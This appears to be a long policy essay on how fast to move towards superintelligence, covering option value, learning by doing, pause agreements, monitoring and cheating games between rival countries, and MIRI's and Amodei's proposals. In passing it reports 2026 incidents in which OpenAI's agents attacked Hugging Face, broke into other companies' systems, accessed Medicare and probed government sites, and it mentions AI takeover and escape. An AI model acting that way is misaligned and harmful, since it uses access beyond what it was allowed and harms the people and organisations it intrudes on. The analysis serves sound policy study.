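The 40 and 60 years maximise discounted output, so they aren't estimates of the safest transition to superintelligence. The old technology in the model carries no risk, so waiting costs money but never threatens survival. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate whether or not anybody adopts the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, where a few early cases show what may follow. But decades without a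 disaster from superintelligence would be poor evidence of its safety if nobody had built it.

### Information that comes only from moving forward

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get without developing a resource from information that they can get only by developing it. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, and their findings strengthen the case for waiting. But a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, and when information comes only from development, the case for doing some development is stronger.

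*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a case of learning by doing that did serious harm. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react, and laboratory measurements could in principle have corrected them more safely. Whether people need to take a dangerous step to learn something often depends on how hard they have looked for another way to learn it.

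It also matters how much development is needed to learn the lesson. The economist whom Fisher and Hanemann were answering had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. In that case, the smallest possible trial is enough, and the argument doesn't support developing the whole site. Similarly, a company has to build capable AI agents to discover how they behave, but it doesn't have to give them to millions of customers. A small trial is less reassuring for a superintelligence, since a system that could escape might be as dangerous in a laboratory as anywhere else.

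In the launch example, suppose that people would learn nothing by waiting alone, but could find out which case holds by building a weaker system and studying it for a year. If building the weaker system carried no risk, the chance of survival would be 82.9 percent, as before. Each percentage point of risk from building it lowers that chance by about 0.8 points. If the risk is above about 4.5 percent, people would do better to skip the weaker system and do ten years of safety work without the information. They should build it only if doing so is much safer than the later launch.

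Repeatedly using a technology that might be dangerous is a particularly bad way to learn whether it is safe. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) studies a technology that is either safe or has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe each time somebody uses it. Suppose people initially think there is a 30 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with each use. Ten uses without a catastrophe would lower their estimate from 30 to 13 percent. But before the first use, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those ten uses is 19.5 percent. That risk might be acceptable when the damage is temporary, as in Pitsuwan's main model, but it is far too high when the catastrophe is existential.

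Pitsuwan also finds that successive generations may experiment either too much or too little. Each generation keeps its gains from using the technology but shares the damage with others, which encourages too much use. But if one generation uses it without harm, the next is more likely to use it too, which puts people still alive from the first at some risk. The first generation may therefore hold back. Competition thus doesn't always push experimentation above the best level. In AI, where companies expect large profits from moving first, too much experimentation seems more likely than too little.

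In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that raises the level of a technology step by step and can never lower it again. The company can learn whether the technology is good or bad by raising the level (learning by doing) and by letting time pass (learning by waiting). Some lessons need both, because a side effect may appear only after a system has been in use long enough. A company that raised the level every few months would never see such an effect in time.

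Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator and a company that gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, and that may know things the regulator doesn't. They show that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case protection. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and it adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The company may stay below the cap. Since the company is more eager than society to take risks, its decision to hold back suggests bad news, and society benefits from the caution. If there are finitely many technology levels, this is also the only policy with the same worst-case protection that the regulator would not later have reason to abandon.

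An adaptive limit could rise quickly if every test went well. But Koh and Sanguanmoo add that people may need time to reduce a technology's harms, and that doing so could be harder at higher levels. This is another reason to reduce the harms while the level is still low, as Gan also concludes.

They consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in early June 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows how quickly a judgement based on the absence of serious harm can go out of date, though it doesn't prove them wrong about 2023, since people survived it and learned from it.

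Gans (2024) also studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and Koh and Sanguanmoo class his work among studies of learning by doing. Gans argues that in many situations, holding companies liable for harm they cause works better than restricting them in advance. That may be true of harms that courts can assess and companies can pay for, but liability offers little protection against existential catastrophe because there may be nobody left to bring a case.

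### Irreversible outcomes of a slow path

The analysis so far covers only one irreversible event, the launch. A slow transition can also lead to permanent losses, most obviously through a nuclear war or an engineered pathogen during the wait. The calculations above already include that danger as state risk, but they leave out the possibility that the controls are never lifted.

A worldwide regime that enforced a slow transition would itself be an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity in poverty or servitude and nobody could ever remove it. In the launch example, the final plan is still safer than launching at once if the chance that it leads to such a regime is below 12.5 percent. If the regime could arise only during the ten extra years of safety work, and not in the first year, the threshold would be about 29 percent.

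A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to classify. People might flourish without superintelligence, using narrower AI to treat disease and prevent wars. They would still face other dangers, and at Ord's rate of 0.08 percent a year, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving 870 years. A ban is irreversible only if later generations cannot repeal it, so one that ended after a century would be a delay. The most worrying case is a ban whose enforcement gave somebody enough power over everyone else to prevent its repeal. How that could happen depends on how the controls are designed.

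Fast transitions also risk lock-in. A company or government that won a race to superintelligence might use it to rule forever, and an AI takeover would be equally permanent. The choice of pace should depend on how much more likely one path is than the other to produce a permanent regime. Extinction is also worse than an outcome that someone might one day reverse, because it leaves no one to reverse it.

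The OECD notes that both the benefits people lose and the costs of a policy can be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore applies to controls as well as launches. If nobody knows whether superintelligence needs permanent worldwide surveillance, not building a surveillance system that people couldn't dismantle has option value. A licensing law with an expiry date, or a treaty that members can leave, preserves more of that value. But controls that are easy to remove may also be too weak to prevent an irreversible launch.

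### How little a long delay costs beside a lost future

Even if a slow transition ends safely, the delay means people enjoy the benefits of superintelligence later. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) illustrates how large this loss can seem. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than 10 trillion lives.

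Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though the losses from delay seem to argue overwhelmingly for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can affect the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the resources stay usable for N years, a delay of D years loses a fraction D/N of their value. With N at one billion, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent. Bostrom therefore estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

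By the same calculation, a delay of 11 years, which the study and safety work might take, would lose about one part in 90 million of the future. Even if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted another million years, one percentage point of safety would be worth 10,000 years of delay.

The figure of 10 million years counts only the time lost and assumes that nothing goes wrong during the delay. Natural extinction risk alone, at its upper bound of one in 870,000 a year, would leave about a 0.001 percent chance of surviving that long. At Ord's rate for all dangers except AI, a delay of 12 to 13 years would add enough risk to cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety. At the superforecasters' lowest rate, that would take about 1,000 years. The limit on how long humanity should wait therefore comes from state risk rather than lost time.

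The argument implies that safety matters far more than the date, which doesn't in itself favour a slow transition. Someone who thinks a fast transition is safer can accept all of it. But it does undermine the claim that the benefits of superintelligence are too large to postpone, because larger future benefits also mean a larger loss if a hurried launch goes wrong.

People who give the future less weight will accept less delay for safety. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, with benefits that don't grow, a gain of one percentage point in safety justifies a delay of only about three months. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting view also gives more weight to speed, and he worked this out in detail in a 2026 paper.

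### Keeping choices open without slowing down

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a way for governments to preserve their options without delaying AI. They think nobody can yet say what transformative AI will be able to do or which rules it will need, and that institutions capable of governing it will take years to build. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending whatever it takes to be ready to regulate later.

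Winter and Bullock propose measures that they say would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. AI companies would have to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to governments. Independent auditors would check whether companies follow their policies, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Governments would pay enough to hire leading experts, test new models themselves and help companies guard model weights against theft.

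Their case against early rules also rests on irreversibility. Regulation tends to outlast the reasons for it, and lawmakers find it hard to change course. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base version whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of which models a law covers. They also favour rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

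Better information about AI's dangers would be valuable under almost any view of the right pace. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government that its agents had accessed Medicare, and a strict reporting rule could shorten such delays. A government that learned about dangers sooner could also intervene more narrowly, which would reduce the risk of a panicked, irreversible response.

The proposal is weaker on whether anyone could act in time. In the launch example, suppose governments don't slow development, and a company will launch after one year unless governments stop it. If they learn by then which case holds and can act on it, the chance of survival is 82.9 percent; otherwise it is 71.8 percent. Preparing without slowing development is then safer than committing in advance to ten years of safety work only if governments have at least a two-thirds chance of being ready. Winter and Bullock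 themselves think institutions take years to build, which would make governments less likely to be ready if superintelligence is close.

Being ready also means having the power to stop a launch. Winter and Bullock leave out a broad expansion of emergency powers because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. Leaving them out lowers the risk of a permanent regime, but a government without the authority to act on a warning would gain nothing from it, however good its information. Rules with agreed triggers could supply some of that authority, provided that legislators pass them before the danger arrives and somebody enforces them when a trigger is met.

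## Could a slow, heavily controlled transition be kept slow and safe?

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to act, but not to slow AI yet. Other people want to slow or stop development now. A failed attempt to do so could leave the world worse off than no attempt, so a fast transition has to be compared with an attempt at a slow one that might fail.

In the earlier example with a speed exponent of 2 and a state risk of 1 percent a year, the total risk is 23.7 percent for a two-year transition and 13.2 percent for a seven-year one. Suppose governments aim for seven years, but their controls might collapse after a five-year pause and set off a two-year sprint, which would bring the total risk to 27.4 percent. Aiming for seven years is then safer than going fast from the start if the controls have more than about a 26 percent chance of holding. If a collapse raised the total risk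 to 40 percent, perhaps because development had moved into secret military projects, the controls would need more than about a 61 percent chance of holding.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful case for control in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom summarises it, they want a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. They regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. The treaty would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence could help build it safely.

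If they are right about the danger, a halt is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly. Suppose that a launch now carries a 95 percent risk and that a 20-year halt would lower this to 90 percent. At Ord's rate, other dangers would add a risk of about 1.6 percent over those 20 years, but the chance of survival would still nearly double, from 5 to 9.8 percent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted an agreement for such a halt because it considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Inspectors would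 track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The agreement would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

Scher and colleagues believe that this agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. They concede that more capable AI or new ways of developing it could weaken the agreement, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

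MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the book's online supplement, advises against starting with smaller steps that only keep open the option of stopping later. Winter and Bullock propose roughly that approach. MIRI thinks the situation is already out of hand and doubts that it will become much clearer before it is too late. This objection is weaker if people first see failures they can survive, as they did in 2026.

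### Slowing down without stopping

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). According to Nolan, these tools would be used if a slowdown ever became necessary. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

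In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. Amodei had concluded that investing in safety wasn't enough if capabilities advanced too quickly for safety work to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each leading company would first give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check how it trains and safeguards its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

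Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment. Under Binder's rule, halving the launch risk in two years requires safety progress of about 35 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, two years would reduce a 20 percent risk only to 16.4 percent. Amodei also says a slowdown must not allow China to overtake the United States and its allies, so until the last step succeeds, democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

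Amodei followed this in November with a second essay, which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken. thezvi's reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", which means developing leading models responsibly so that competitors copy its good practices. Competitors also respond by racing towards superintelligence, and spreading good practices does not make up for that if even the best ones are inadequate. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public when Amodei called for restraint. A company in that position has reasons to resume development quickly, which is a good argument for the outside evaluators he proposes.

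### A leader that pauses alone

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

How long a leader can wait depends on how its rival makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind and keeps advancing while the leader stands still. The rival does its own research and also learns from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, so in the model it takes about 12 months to overtake the leader.

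If the follower's own research moved at a constant speed, the time it needed would be

T = ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13.2 percent and u at 3.9, T is 12 months. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would need only six. Gan takes both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement and infers the importance of copying from them, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than a measurement.

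The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. It starts from Gan's scenario in which full-speed development by one country carries a 75 percent risk, and safety research continues during the pauses. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening. The last column assumes that both countries complete the transition.

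| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A pause in the leading country achieves little if a careless rival will build the same systems afterwards. In these figures, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it learned equally fast, the risk in the last column after a pause by the leader alone would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. The leader can therefore benefit from sharing safety research with a rival.

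When a country has a rival, slowing down can increase the danger, and the stage at which it slows down matters a great deal. Gan finds that a cap on monthly risk would lower the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if it had no rival. With a follower racing, the same cap raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent, because it holds the leader back near the end while the follower draws level with an equally dangerous system. But if the leader spends 5 percent of its computing power on capability research and 25 percent on safety throughout, the global probability falls to 41 percent.

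People who favour a slowdown reply that a leader can protect its lead. Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and protecting models better against theft. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying would lengthen the leader's longest pause from 12 to 15.2 months and reduce the risk after the pause from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, would lengthen the pause to 13.4 months and reduce the risk to 24 percent. These measures would gain some months, but a slowdown of several years requires the rival to slow down too.

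### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each may be tempted to resume in secret. In Gan's game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that resumes secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors discover the secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. With a probability d of timely discovery, cheating is worth

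d × 1 + (1 − d) × 3.2,

so it is no better than cooperating if d is at least 32 percent.

When two countries pause AI development, inspectors must discover any secret programme before the cheating country overtakes the other. The longer the pause lasts, the less time they have to do this, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. This is because computing power keeps growing, and a secret programme that starts later can use more of it. Inspectors then have to search more thoroughly, which costs more.

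| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to overtake | Monitoring cost for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than that. The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, and cooperation then ends. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last through month 31.8, by which time too little of the planned three-year pause would remain for cheating to succeed. If it cost twice as much, no agreement could start. With a two-month delay in restarting after a discovery, cooperation would end in month 10.9. If inspectors also verified that the follower did as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more, and it would last until month 25.5.

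The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause development from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these agreements lasts. But in Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power grows. Freezing the stock of chips as well as pausing development would remove that cause, which is a point in favour of the wider ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

Closely matched rivals have less time. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start unless monitoring became cheaper. Halving the original cost of monitoring would be enough.

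Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and he treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. But in his scenario, a leader that restarted on schedule after three years would still finish first. A government that cared only about who finishes first would therefore have less reason to cheat, or to fear cheating, than he assumes.

A 32 percent chance of discovery is also a low standard when extinction is possible. It deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but one that cheats anyway goes undetected 68 percent of the time. Lowering the chance of undetected cheating to 10 percent at the start of the pause would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating.

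The threat to restart must also be believable. If racing carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat doesn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement holds until about month 10. In a milder scenario with a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable immediately, but governments would gain so little from cooperating that they would stop paying for monitoring within days. An agreement based only on national advantage can therefore fail both when the danger is very high and when it is fairly low.

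### When a country is better off pausing

Gan assumes that each country would prefer to cheat if it could get away with it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes competing AI companies the same way. But the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a country may prefer to pause if its fear of losing control of superintelligence is strong enough.

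In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. A country that races is more likely to get superintelligence first, but if it does, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. A country that pauses accepts a lower chance of being first and carries no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If W is 1, losing safely is worth nothing. If its rival pauses, a country also prefers to pause when

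C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1,

where P is its chance of losing if both countries choose the same policy, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. A similar formula gives the higher value of C at which it would pause even while its rival raced. The table applies both formulas to evenly matched countries.

| Conditions | Racing is the only stable outcome if C is below | Pausing is the only stable outcome if C is above |
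|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. A moratorium is easier to reach when the prize for winning is smaller or the race is less predictable.

Countries with unequal chances of winning may choose different policies. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning when both follow the same policy, the winner takes all, and σ is 0.1. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races. The laggard has little to lose by racing because it would almost certainly lose a safe contest. If C is above 3.6, both pause. The laggard is therefore harder to persuade, and an offer to share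 the benefits of superintelligence might persuade it with less effort than inspections would, because losing would be less bad for it.

The two models give different results mostly because they assign different values to catastrophe. Leaving aside development costs, winning is worth 5 to a country in Gan's example, losing safely is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0. On Roussel and colleagues' scale, this is a C of only 0.25, so their model would also predict a race. C would be far above every threshold in the table for a government that cared about all future generations, and close to zero for one that saw conquest by a rival as almost as bad as extinction.

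Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, that year's Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, but this is weak evidence of what a president would give up to reduce that risk.

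Other simplifications in their model also favor a moratorium. In the model, pausing removes all risk from AI, and a country that pauses can still get superintelligence safely. This leaves out state risk and the possibility that safety research fails. Each country chooses only once, so it cannot agree to a pause and cheat later.

David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, responds to the objection about rivalry by pointing out that former enemies have formed military coalitions when they faced an urgent common threat. The comparison is encouraging, but those allies could usually see the threat, and none of them expected to gain by creating it. A government that doubts the danger of superintelligence may think mainly about what it could gain by building it.

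### Secret and military projects

Bostrom warns that a ban on AI development could push the work underground or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. If a pause exempted national security, development would shift from companies to armed forces, which might focus more on destructive uses, reveal less to the public and do less competent alignment work.

Supporters of an international agreement have a good reply to the last point, which is that the agreement should allow no military exemption. Bostrom agrees that an effectively verified ban on all new frontier systems might avoid some of these dangers. Under Plan A, as Gan describes it, each side would declare its computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and confine training runs to audited sites. A training project would be hard to hide as long as frontier models require large numbers of specialised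 chips, as they do now.

Better algorithms may reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If they cut it to a tenth, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what previously took 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues would forbid the research that leads to such improvements, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can tell what a few researchers are working on. Those enforcing a long halt would therefore have to lower the limits on computing power over time or watch researchers more closely.

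Inspections also reveal secrets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can itself threaten a country's security. His monitoring costs leave out this risk, so real governments may refuse inspections that they could easily afford. Broad participation is possible, since nearly every country agreed under the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But compliance checks under the protocol rely on data that countries report themselves, not on foreign inspectors entering military sites.

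An agreement can also lead to conflict if one country wrongly accuses another of cheating. Gan's game doesn't cover this case, since it includes only true findings of cheating. A false alarm could end the pause even though both sides had kept to it, and both would then race with the extra computing power built up in the meantime.

### Enforcement and concentrated power

Whoever enforces a worldwide halt must be able to stop any government or company from developing AI. Bostrom fears that this could push the world toward totalitarianism.

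How much risk of a permanent tyranny people should accept from a halt depends on how dangerous they think AI is. In the earlier example, where 20 years reduce the launch risk from 95 to 90 percent, the halt is safer than an immediate launch even if it has a 49 percent chance of producing a permanent tyranny. Someone who expects the same 20 years to reduce the risk from 10 to 5 percent should accept at most about a 3.7 percent chance. This explains some of the disagreement between Yudkowsky's supporters and people who take the dangers of AI seriously but fear a world government more.

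Supporters can reply that inspecting chips and large data centres is much less intrusive than watching everybody, and that a race may give one company or government overwhelming power with nobody inspecting it. Both replies are persuasive for a halt of a few years, but less so if training eventually needs so little computing power that inspectors have to monitor ordinary computers and private research.

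A temporary ban might also never end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to someone who has resolved to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, they decide to wait a little longer. Even without this inconsistency, younger and healthier people may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new generation will have its own reasons for delay. Competition would normally prevent this, but under a strict global ban nobody could go ahead without permission. He thinks a ban is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement against AI than from a technical judgement about safety.

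MIRI's supporters would answer that launching too early is worse, because only the ban can be reversed. A fixed end date would offer some protection and, in Gan's model, would also make cheating harder. If the first pause lasted less than 12 months, a follower that cheated would not have time to overtake the leader before the leader restarted. After a year in which inspectors confirmed that both sides complied, an extension would have to be shorter than 8.6 months to have the same effect. But short terms require repeated negotiations, any of which could fail.

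### Other ways a pause could backfire

A pause can do harm even without a secret programme or a tyrant. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Bostrom adds that people will take later warnings less seriously if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows. Poorly designed rules could keep companies busy with paperwork without making their systems safer. A ban could also cause a recession and make people more willing to fight over what remains, or it could provoke AI companies into uniting against safety researchers.

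These are reasons to pause for stated purposes and measure progress towards them, but not to wait for certainty, which could make the pause too late. Bostrom also acknowledges that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative to pausing.

The events of 2026 suggest that warnings can stay credible even when disaster hasn't happened. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Axios reports that Sam Altman, previously a leading advocate of faster AI, then said that companies might have to slow down to give society "enough time" to adapt. A visible but survivable failure may build more support for control than years of argument, though nobody can count on one happening before a disaster.

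### The pauses and agreements of 2026

Companies' pauses so far have been partial and short. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped further work with its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

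These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work at short notice without being legally required to, at least after its own systems have caused trouble. OpenAI ended its August pauses once it judged that it had strengthened its safeguards enough, but it stopped again within a month of restarting its largest run. The new incident may have involved a different weakness, but a company under commercial pressure may also resume too soon.

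They reveal much less about a slowdown lasting years. Two weeks is only about 4 percent of the time a leader could pause alone in Gan's baseline, so no rival had a real chance to overtake. No inspector had to prove that nobody was training in secret. Investors and employees waited only weeks for work to resume, and the companies had obvious faults to fix. Nobody learned whether safety research would remain productive once those were fixed, or whether a government would lift controls it had held for a decade.

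Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable for a company acting alone, since a pause that hands the lead to a less careful competitor may not make anyone safer. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause when the race is closest, which is when they are most tempted to rush.

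Governments could solve this problem by binding all the companies at once, but they have not done so. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on superintelligence that the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes as voluntary. It covers internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, and a company could have all three while developing AI at full speed. External auditors could still be useful later, because somebody would need to check that companies were keeping to any agreed limit.

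The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it gives neither the right to inspect the other's data centres, which a verified pause would require.

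Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei also supports chip restrictions, which may let the United States wait longer but give China a reason to see safety as a pretext.

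Governments could do much of the preparation for a pause before they agree to one. They could register large data centres, develop ways to check training runs without exposing military secrets, and practise joint inspections. There are two reasons to start early. Scher and colleagues expect progress in AI to make verification harder, and in Gan's model, the longer computing power grows, the less time a follower needs to overtake the leader. By the time both countries want an agreement, they may be unable to verify one that they could have verified today.
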